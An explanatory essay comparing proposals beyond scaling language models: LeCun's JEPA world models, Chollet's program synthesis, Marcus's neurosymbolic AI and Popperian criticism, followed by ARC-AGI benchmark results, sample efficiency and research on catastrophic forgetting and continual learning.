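Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Gary Marcus think language models represent the world in the wrong form. LeCun wants models that predict abstract descriptions of what will happen next, Chollet wants systems that search for short programs, and Marcus wants symbols and variables to work alongside neural networks. None of these proposals involves copying the brain in detail. Some followers of the philosopher Karl Popper add that a general intelligence has to guess at explanations that its data don't contain.

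### Predicting a description of the next frame

LeCun calls language models a dead end and left Meta in 2025 to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that LeCun does not consider current models intelligent, because he thinks intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training rather than in accumulated knowledge. This is close to Chollet's definition, but LeCun proposes a different remedy.

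His technical objection is that the way language models predict text does not suit video. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Suppose a ball is about to hit a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. A network that minimises the squared error of each pixel does best by predicting a half-bright ball in both places, which never happens. Video generators avoid this blur by generating one possible future, but they still have to produce every detail, down to each leaf and blade of grass.

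In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor takes the current embedding, and in some versions an action, and predicts the next frame's embedding rather than its pixels. In Pac-Man, the embedding might capture where the ghosts are and ignore the colour of the walls. MuZero's hidden states leave out detail in a similar way, but MuZero learns from the game's rewards which details matter. A JEPA needs no rewards, so it can learn from ordinary video.

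JEPA is a new algorithm within deep learning. Recent versions use transformers for both networks and train them by gradient descent, so the main change is what the networks learn to predict.

Predicting embeddings doesn't fully solve the problem of the ball. A predictor that outputs a single embedding will still average the two futures unless the encoder has learned to discard the ball's direction, which an agent sometimes needs to know. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a variant that predicts a range of possible embeddings, but researchers have studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

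### How a JEPA can fail to learn anything

Predicting embeddings introduces a problem that pixel prediction doesn't have, called representation collapse. The encoder can give every frame the same embedding, such as a list of zeros. The predictor can then reach zero error by always outputting zeros, without either network learning anything about the frames.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) prevented collapse in *V-JEPA 2*, a video model from Meta, by keeping two copies of the encoder. The first learns by gradient descent. The second supplies the embeddings to be predicted, and its weights are a slowly moving average of the first's. Gradient descent never adjusts the second copy directly, so it can't simply pull the targets towards whatever is easiest to predict. This works in practice, but nobody fully understands why.

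Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used a simpler method that trains the encoder and predictor together on

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Here z is the embedding of the next frame, ẑ is the prediction, Z is the set of embeddings in a batch of training data, and λ is usually 0.1. SIGReg, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in *LeJEPA* (2025), projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random lines and penalises each projection by how far it departs from a bell curve. If the embeddings collapse to a single point, their projection onto every line is also a single point, so the penalty is large. If the projections onto all possible lines are bell curves, the embeddings must follow a multidimensional bell curve.

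*LeJEPA* claims that this eliminates collapse by design. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that the embeddings don't reach the intended shape in practice, and also argued that the target is too strict. Their looser penalty matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a large set of images with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Their criticism concerns how best to prevent collapse and doesn't challenge the idea of predicting embeddings.

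### A robot arm that plans from pictures

Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip, and the model learned to predict the embeddings of the missing patches. This stage did not teach the model what actions do. To build the full system, V-JEPA 2-AC, they then froze the encoder and trained a smaller predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. The robot clips included failed attempts and had no labels or rewards.

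To use it, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The program samples 800 possible movements, predicts the embedding that would follow each one, and measures how far it is from the goal picture's embedding. If the goal's embedding were (3, 1) and two movements led to (2, 1) and (0, 2), the distances would be 1 and 4, so the search would continue near the first movement. After ten rounds of narrowing down, the robot makes one movement, takes a new picture and starts again. (A real embedding here contains about 360,000 numbers, more than the frame's 197,000 colour values, so an abstract description isn't necessarily a short one.)

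The researchers tested the system in two labs that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate the movements in over a million robot recordings. They had trained Octo further on recordings from the same type of arm.

| Task | Octo, success | V-JEPA 2-AC, success |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
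| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

In one of the labs, the researchers also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with a planner that used Nvidia's video generation model, Cosmos. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, although it evaluated ten times as many candidate movements, and succeeded in 80 per cent of pick-and-place trials with the cup and 50 per cent with the box.

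These results are good evidence that watching video can teach a model much of what a robot needs, and that a small amount of experience with actions can supply the rest. The success rates are rough, however. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at only grasping it, so success must have depended partly on how each trial was set up. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

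The more serious limit is that the system planned only one movement ahead. People did the long-range planning for the pick-and-place tasks. They gave the system three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and a fixed timetable for switching between them. Assran and colleagues explain that longer plans are difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

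Scale helped here too. More videos, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution together raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4 percentage points. Someone who believes in scaling could accept JEPA as a better training objective for video and change little else.

### What has followed

Maes and colleagues built a small JEPA with 15 million parameters that trains on one chip in a few hours and plans up to 48 times faster than a system that relies on a large pretrained encoder. They tested it on simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block on a flat surface or moving between two rooms. *LeWAM* (2026) adds a network that proposes promising actions, so the planner doesn't have to start from random ones. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses a JEPA to plan with whole skills, which resemble the options in Sutton's OaK. These are steps towards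 longer plans, but the systems are still far from being able to run a household or a company.

AMI Labs wants to build world models that can simulate cause and effect beyond the physical world. According to Transformer, its backers hope an agent could then break a goal such as launching in a new market into progressively smaller steps. The company has a partnership with the healthcare firm Nabla, according to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*. It has not announced a product. In September 2026 its co-founder Michael Rabbat said it was still researching and building, and gave no timetable, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. The published evidence therefore comes mostly from Meta and universities.

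In October 2026, LeCun and Balestriero claimed that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, as Cadot reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026). Even if other researchers confirm this, someone would still have to show that a better internal picture leads to better decisions.

Other builders of world models disagree with LeCun about whether a model should produce images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates video and three-dimensional scenes, and the company says its performance keeps improving with more computing power. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the scene so that people can check the prediction against what really happens.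 This is a real advantage because a representation that leaves out something important can give a small prediction error but a bad plan, and the numbers alone don't show what is missing.

### Searching for a program

Chollet thinks deep learning handles abstraction well when it depends on similarity, as in recognising a cat. Another kind of abstraction consists of exact rules, and he thinks the natural way to represent a rule is a short program. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to build systems that use a learned model to guide program synthesis, the search for a program that meets a specification.

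A small puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI shows how it works. Each digit stands for a colour, with 0 for black, and slashes separate the rows of a 3 × 3 grid. The task is to work out the rule from two demonstrations and apply it to a new grid.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 100 / 110 / 100 | 002 / 022 / 002 |
| Second demonstration | 110 / 010 / 000 | 022 / 020 / 000 |
| Test | 001 / 101 / 011 | ? |

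Suppose the system has ten basic operations, including "change colour 1 to 2", "mirror left to right" and "rotate by half a turn". It tries each program on the demonstrations. No single operation works. "Rotate, then change colour" gives the right answer for the first demonstration because that shape looks the same when flipped top to bottom. It gives the wrong answer for the second, 000 / 020 / 022, so the system rejects it. "Mirror, then change colour" fits both demonstrations and gives 200 / 202 / 220 for the test.

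There are only 100 two-step programs here, so a computer can try them all. With 100 operations and five steps, there would be ten billion. The learned model makes the search manageable by estimating from the demonstrations which operations are likely. If it gives each of the five correct operations a probability of 0.3, the correct program has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. Since the probabilities of all the five-step programs add up to 1, at most 411 of them can be that probable. A search that starts with the most probable programs will therefore find the correct one within 411 tries.

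Someone still has to supply the operations from which a system builds programs. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, began with a few and added its own. When several solutions shared a piece of code, it stored that piece as a new operation. It also trained the network that guided its search, using both the problems it had solved and problems it had made up. Chollet wants a growing library of this sort, which would also let a system retain what it learns without changing old weights.

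This approach is the bottom rung of the ladder, a program that writes, tests and revises explicit rules. But people can also build a version of it from known parts. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each ARC puzzle and chose among them by running them on the demonstrations. The language model guided the search and Python supplied the operations. If this is enough, Chollet is right about the form rules should take but wrong that AGI needs a new kind of system to find them. Recent ARC-AGI scores from systems built around language models make it harder to defend the claim that a new kind of system is needed.

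### Rules that hold for any value

Marcus's case for symbols goes back to experiments he published in 1998 and developed in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers, but used only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it tended to output 1110. Each output digit had its own weights, and those for the last digit had been trained only to produce 0. A person who sees the same examples will usually infer that the output equals the input.

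A symbol system can state that rule as "output = x", where x can stand for any number, including numbers unlike any in the examples. Marcus also wants structured representations, which keep "the dog bit the man" distinct from "the man bit the dog", and separate records for individuals, so that facts about one person aren't wrongly applied to similar people. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with machinery of this kind.

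In the 1970s, researchers built purely symbolic systems by interviewing doctors about bacterial infections and writing down hundreds of if-then rules. Transformer observes that this left out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words. Marcus wants neural networks to handle perception and learning while symbols handle rules, rather than a return to purely symbolic systems. His proposal goes outside deep learning, but its symbolic half is older than deep learning, so an approach outside deep learning isn't necessarily new.

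The original experiment is weaker evidence against transformers than against the networks of the 1990s. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described parts of transformers called induction heads. When a token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head finds that occurrence and copies the token that followed it. This works even for random sequences of tokens, so an induction head behaves much like a rule with a variable, although nobody programmed it. But induction heads don't make transformers reliable at following rules over many steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs one at a time. The models failed completely on large stacks, even when the prompt contained the algorithm.

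A language model that can run code can solve the puzzle for any number of discs with a few lines of Python, because the interpreter uses variables to record the position of every disc exactly. Marcus argued in July 2025 that models with code interpreters vindicate neurosymbolic AI. On that reading, leading systems already have what he asked for, through a new combination of known parts.

However, a problem has to be translated into symbols before code can work on it. That is easy for a puzzle, but harder when an assistant has to decide whether three emails signed "J. Lee" come from one customer. If the language model wrongly records the senders as one person, the program will calculate that person's refund correctly from the record and the answer will still be wrong. Marcus wants the system's understanding of people and events to be explicit and open to correction throughout, and adding a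 code interpreter at the end of a neural network doesn't provide that. Whether AGI needs it depends on how reliable the translation becomes, which researchers could find out by scaling models further.

### Conjecture and criticism

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) makes the most radical proposal. It builds on Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, who hold that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then look for errors in them. In their view, observations don't logically imply a new explanation, so it has to start as a guess, however much data is available.

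Thomas argues that a language model can't conjecture in this sense because its hypothesis space, the set of all the predictors it could become, is fixed. Once engineers choose the architecture, vocabulary and maximum input length, training only moves the model within this set, so the model can't correct an error if doing so requires a predictor outside it. He compares the model to a pocket calculator, which contains real knowledge but can't form a new idea about arithmetic.

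His other argument is that watching the world doesn't reveal what will happen when someone intervenes in it. Suppose a switch and a lamp are always on or off together, and are on half the time. The switch may control the lamp, or a hidden timer may control both. A recording would look the same either way. If someone turns the switch on by hand, the lamp will be on in the first case, but only half the time in the second. Even a model that has learned the recording perfectly can't predict the effect of turning on the switch without some further assumption.

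The argument about intervention is sound, but it applies only to passive learning, such as the first stage of V-JEPA 2's training, and not to systems that act. The robot data in the second stage recorded what the arm did, reinforcement learning consists of interventions, and a language model with a computer can change a line of code to see what breaks. Text also contains many reports of experiments that people have run.

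The argument about hypothesis spaces is less convincing. A person's genes don't change when they think of a new theory, so human brains also stay within some fixed set of possible states. The important questions are whether the set is large enough and whether the system can find the good ideas in it. Thomas accepts that external memory enlarges the set. A language model that can store files and write programs can in principle express any theory that a computer can represent.

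Finding good ideas is the harder part, and Thomas offers no algorithm for it. He says he is proposing only definitions and principles that might help with an explanatory theory of AGI, not the theory itself. One principle is that a system should represent the world as separate mechanisms, so that it can change one without changing the others. His view therefore belongs at the bottom of the ladder, because nobody has yet turned this new principle into a learner. Existing systems already go through small cycles of conjecture and criticism when they write a program, run the tests and revise it, but they don't usually detect on their own that the tests check the wrong thing.

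### World models inside language models

A common reply to all these critics is that language models already have internal models of the world. This is hard to settle because people use the term "world model" for everything from video generators to the knowledge implicit in how an agent acts, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Representing the current state of the world is also different from predicting how an action will change it.

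The evidence that networks represent the state of the world is fairly strong. Kenneth Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside a transformer trained on Othello moves. When they edited the activations to change the colour of a piece on that represented board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The edit shows that the network uses the information. Reading the board out of the activations with a separate program would not show this, because the program might be working out part of the board itself. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple linear calculation on the activations of Llama 2, a language model, could recover the approximate latitude and longitude of places named in the text.

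A network can predict well on familiar problems without having learned an accurate internal model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The transformers nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that don't exist, and forced detours made them much less reliable. These were small networks trained only on directions, so a large language model may do better.

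Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approached the question from the other side by proving what a capable agent must have learned. Their agent can see the full state of its environment, and it pursues goals made up of as many as n steps. Its chance of reaching any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Suppose that an action leads to a certain result with probability P. The theorem says that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate of P whose error is at most

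√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the goals have up to 11 steps, the error is at most 0.24. With 101 steps it is at most 0.07. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

The proof relies on giving the agent choices. To find out how often a Pac-Man ghost turns left at a junction, an experimenter could give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways: by visiting the junction 100 times and seeing at most 40 left turns, or by visiting it 100 times and seeing more than 40. A competent agent will pursue the more likely outcome, and its first move can show which one it has chosen. Repeating the test with other numbers narrows down the probability. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment even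 though the agent failed some goals completely.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action, and Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent needs no world model. They assumed a finite environment whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

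The theorem has less bearing on the dispute over language models than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a general agent must contain a world model, but not that a language model is or will become a general agent. A language model that reliably completes long tasks in software must have learned a good deal about how software behaves, but that doesn't show that it knows anything about kitchens. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Richens and colleagues take their result as a reason to build explicit world models, as LeCun wants to, since no general agent can avoid learning one. But the result also means that LeCun can't rule out language models just because they weren't built with a separate part for predicting the world.

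## Whether known methods can learn from little data and keep learning

Critics of today's AI systems disagree about what should replace them, but they largely agree that these systems lack the human ability to solve problems unlike any seen before, pick up a skill from little experience, and go on learning for decades. Known methods have done much better on the first of these than on the other two.

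### Puzzles that can't be memorised

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known measure of how systems handle unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, consists of puzzles like the one about mirroring a shape and changing its colour. Each has its own rule and only a few demonstrations, so remembering the answers to other puzzles doesn't help much. GPT-3 solved none, and GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computing power.

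ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. For instance, a small key in the corner of the grid might show which colour to give shapes with one hole and which to give shapes with two. Leading models at first scored below 10 per cent. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

In both tests the solver sees everything it needs at the start, but in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, it enters a simple turn-based game without instructions and must work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The score depends on how many actions this takes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. If the median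 is 40, a model that takes 80 gets only part of the credit.

People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but not everyone solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

The first models tested on the games scored almost nothing, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their attempts to find out why. In one example, described in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one action turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two to work out that it had to line up the container before pouring. In a different game, GPT-5.5 misidentified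 what it was playing as Breakout, the brick-breaking arcade game, and wasted its moves acting on that error.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in early July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent two weeks later. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same standard conditions. GPT-6 Astra took unusually precise notes. During each game it made up a shorthand for where things were, how they interacted and what to do next. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

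In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found this "extraordinarily" vindicating because he had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The result vindicates him only partly, since he wanted engineers to build symbols into the system, whereas Astra developed its own notation as it played.

### One model, two scores

To play a game, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it each screen, carries out its moves and controls what it can still see of its earlier work. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the private reasoning behind each move and condenses the older part of a long conversation, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

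| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's researchers had worked out most of the explanation in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled them. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to a sixth.

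TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still beat its own best Standard score by 34 points with reasoning switched off in the adapter. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain there presumably comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the history. But TNW's title overstates the harness's role. Sol had the same two features and scored only 38.3 per cent, though on a different set of games. Under the Standard harness, where the comparison is fair, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months.

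The adapter also contains no hints about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which only lets the model keep its train of thought, as the human testers kept theirs. However, deciding what to remember is part of learning a game, and Astra does it imperfectly when it has to rely on its own notes. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

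Some harnesses let a model write and run code. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and then a model of moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize counts this as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running agents, says Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in its harness, against an official 30.16 per cent. If this self-reported figure is accurate, the official score badly understated what the older model could do with a better way to manage its work.

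Other companies' models have since caught up. ARC Prize's table, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The table doesn't specify a harness for each score, but its 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 can only match the adapter result, so none of these scores should be compared with Astra's 62.7. Inkling 2 Small, one of the smaller models in the table, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can be good at fixed puzzles and still very poor at exploring.

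ARC Prize warns that the games have closed, predictable rules and fixed goals, unlike most of life. For such problems, the remedy seems to have been scale and a new combination of known parts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and alignment. The company has published little about how Astra works, so it may include a new algorithm, but the jump from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent didn't need one.

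### Words, miles and moves

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Within a game, then, Astra now learns from less experience than a typical person does, but producing a model that can do this took a vast amount of experience.

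Comparisons of how much data people and models learn from usually use language. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for training models on little text, estimate that a child encounters at most about 100 million words by age 13. That is roughly 130 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, about 115,000 times as many.

The ratio is similar for driving. A writer for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence test in Florida, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have driven more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation.

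Neither ratio is quite fair. Children see and touch things as well as hearing words. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as the text in a large language model's training data. But children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so the quantity of visual data can't be the main reason children need fewer words. A language model also knows far more chemistry and law than a 13-year-old. The learner driver already has 16 years' experience of moving objects and other people. Waymo's cars could have learned from fewer miles than they have driven so far, and they have to be much safer than a teenager.

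Even so, if these objections made each ratio a hundred times too large, a gap of about a thousand would remain.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the fundamental problem is that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He thought this explained why models did so well on difficult tests but made baffling mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when it fixed the second.

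Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate more, and train on them all.

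Sutskever accepted that evolution did much of a person's learning in advance for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But he argued that reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain how people learn them. Since people learn these quickly and reliably too, he concluded that people have a better learning algorithm and not just a better starting point.

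Andrej Karpathy calls pretraining a crude version of evolution. Dario Amodei places it somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, since a network starts with random weights and a brain doesn't. If they are right, the fair comparison is between how people and trained models handle something new, rather than between a child's 100 million words and a model's 15 trillion tokens.

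Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which came after Sutskever spoke, are the best evidence for this reply. They weaken his claim that models generalise far worse than people, at least for short games with clear rules. They don't affect his argument about programming and mathematics. The human genome is far too small to hold as much information as a model takes from its training data. Whatever people inherit through it must be more compact, perhaps closer to a learning algorithm, and that would support Sutskever.

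The reply also works only where the training data exists. A developer can do one enormous pretraining run and reuse the result, much as nobody has to repeat evolution for each baby. But a new employee at a small factory learns from a few weeks of experience which supplier to trust and which machine sticks in cold weather, and no amount of internet text covers that.

### Training on a child's share of text

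Since 2023, the annual BabyLM competition has had researchers train language models on 10 million or 100 million words. In the first year, the winning entries used a modified transformer, and on the competition's tests they outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many of the test questions require the model to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A transformer evidently doesn't need much more text than a child to learn a good deal of grammar. These results are only weak evidence of how much it needs to learn to plan a holiday or diagnose a fault.

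Many entrants tried presenting text in order from easy to difficult, roughly as parents do, but this rarely helped. In 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computing power tended to do better, even when the amount of text was fixed.

Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford pursued that finding in 2025. They asked how well a network could be trained on 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. Training on the same text many times normally makes a network memorise it and get worse at predicting other text. They reduced this problem with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, and found that the best setting was 30 times the usual one. They also trained several networks on the same text and averaged their predictions, which cancels some of the networks' individual mistakes. They estimated that these changes together could match a standard training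 recipe given 5.17 times as much data.

That estimate assumes ever larger networks and ever more of them, but a smaller network trained to imitate the group kept most of the benefit of averaging. A factor of five is useful to a company running out of text, but it only reduces a gap of 115,000 to 22,000.

A larger change to the method may get more out of limited data. Diffusion language models learn to fill in words missing from anywhere in a passage, whereas ordinary ones always predict the next word. Each pass over the same text therefore gives them different gaps to fill. In 2025 Jinjie Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model with a billion parameters repeatedly on the same billion tokens. It scored over 56 per cent on a test of common-sense sentence completion where guessing gives 25. This is a new algorithm within deep learning, though it needs far more computing power to learn from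 less data.

The ARC-AGI puzzles are also a convenient test of learning from little data, because there are only about a thousand of them. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that scored 44 per cent after learning from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It trained on the puzzles themselves, including the demonstrations from the test puzzles but not their answers. In September 2026 a team at the technology company Cognizant raised the score to about 76 per cent, using 75 million parameters and a little over four hours on one chip (*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026).

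Neither model was trained on internet text, so general pretraining isn't the only way to solve such puzzles. But Cognizant's researchers gave theirs a lot of help by building the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the network and adding altered copies of the puzzles to the training set. On ARC-AGI-2 the same approach scored only about 17 per cent. *The Bitter Lesson* describes this trade-off, in which human knowledge of a problem can replace a great deal of data but the resulting system does little else.

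Scaling has produced models that learn quickly from information in their prompts, but the amount of data needed to train such a model has hardly fallen towards what a child needs. The improvements in pretraining are mostly new combinations of old techniques. If Sutskever is right about human learning, researchers have not yet found the algorithm that would close this gap in sample efficiency.

### Why networks forget

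Suppose a tiny network predicts a number by multiplying each of two inputs by its own weight and adding the results. It starts with both weights at 0 and learns that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. Gradient descent raises both weights to 1, which gives the correct answer. It then learns that (1, 0) should give 3. Only the first weight affects this answer, so gradient descent raises it from 1 to 3. Now the inputs (1, 1) give 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2, so training on the second example has undone what the network learned from the first.

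Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a network that learned to add one to a number, then learned to add two and could no longer add one. In the example above, weights of 3 and −1 would get both answers right, so a lack of capacity didn't cause the forgetting. Gradient descent missed those weights because it was reducing the error on only the second example.

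If training alternates between the two examples, the network finds those weights. This is essentially why developers shuffle all the data for pretraining, and why they usually replay some of the old data with the new when they add knowledge later. Replay works, but a system that learned all day for years would have more and more old data to replay, and the company using it might not be allowed to keep that data.

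A second problem, called loss of plasticity, is that a network that keeps learning for long enough can become worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then two other kinds, and so on through thousands of pairs. In one set of runs, its accuracy on each new pair fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. A simulated ant learning to walk by RL also lost plasticity when the friction of the floor kept changing.

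Many units in the networks had stopped responding to any input, others duplicated each other, and the weights had grown large. To fix these problems, Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, Sutton's method of adding new random units during training.

The algorithm trains the network as usual but also keeps a running score of how useful each unit is:

usefulness = |activity| × sum of |outgoing weights|

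A unit with an activity of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. A unit that never responds scores 0. Periodically, the algorithm takes the lowest-scoring unit that isn't too new and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't affect the network's output until it has learned something. The replacement rate can be very low. At a rate of one unit in 100,000 per update, a layer of 500 units replaces one unit every 200 updates.

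With this change, the network kept learning new pairs of images as well as it had at the start, or slightly better. Some simpler techniques, such as shrinking the weights and adding a little random noise, also helped considerably.

According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The experiments in *Nature* don't establish this, because they measured how well a network learned its current task, not how much it remembered of earlier ones. A network could keep learning new tasks while forgetting all the old ones. Sutton relies on individual step sizes to protect old knowledge, but he and Javed have not yet published a large system that combines them with continual backpropagation.

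### Changing the weights after release

Other researchers have tried to let trained language models keep learning. One approach, test-time training, adjusts a model's weights for each problem. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT applied it to ARC-AGI-1. Given a puzzle with four demonstrations, their program hid one, trained the model to predict it from the other three, and repeated this with each demonstration and with rotated or recoloured versions. The program trained a small set of weights added to a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model then solved 53 per cent of a public set of puzzles, up to six times as many as without this extra training. The program discarded the added weights after each puzzle, so nothing the model learned carried over to the next one.

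Arnuv Tandon and colleagues applied the same idea to long documents in 2025. Their transformer has direct access to only the last 8,000 tokens. As it processes a document, it updates some of its weights to better predict the text it has just processed, which stores part of that text's content in those weights. The initial training includes such updates, so that the model starts from weights that a few updates will improve. A version with 3 billion parameters benefited as much from longer documents as an ordinary transformer with full attention, and it ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. It kept the gist of the text, rather as a human reader does, but was much worse than the ordinary transformer at retrieving an exact detail, such as a code number buried in the text.

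Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed a more general scheme called nested learning, also in 2025. They observed that a standard language model has only two update speeds, since its activations change with every token and its weights never change after training. Their model, Hope, adds memory blocks that update at different intervals. One block might change every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand, so the slower one can retain information after the faster one has overwritten it. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged about 57 per cent on a set of language and common-sense tests, against about 52 for a transformer of the same size. The score is encouraging for the architecture, but such tests don't show whether a system improves over months of use.

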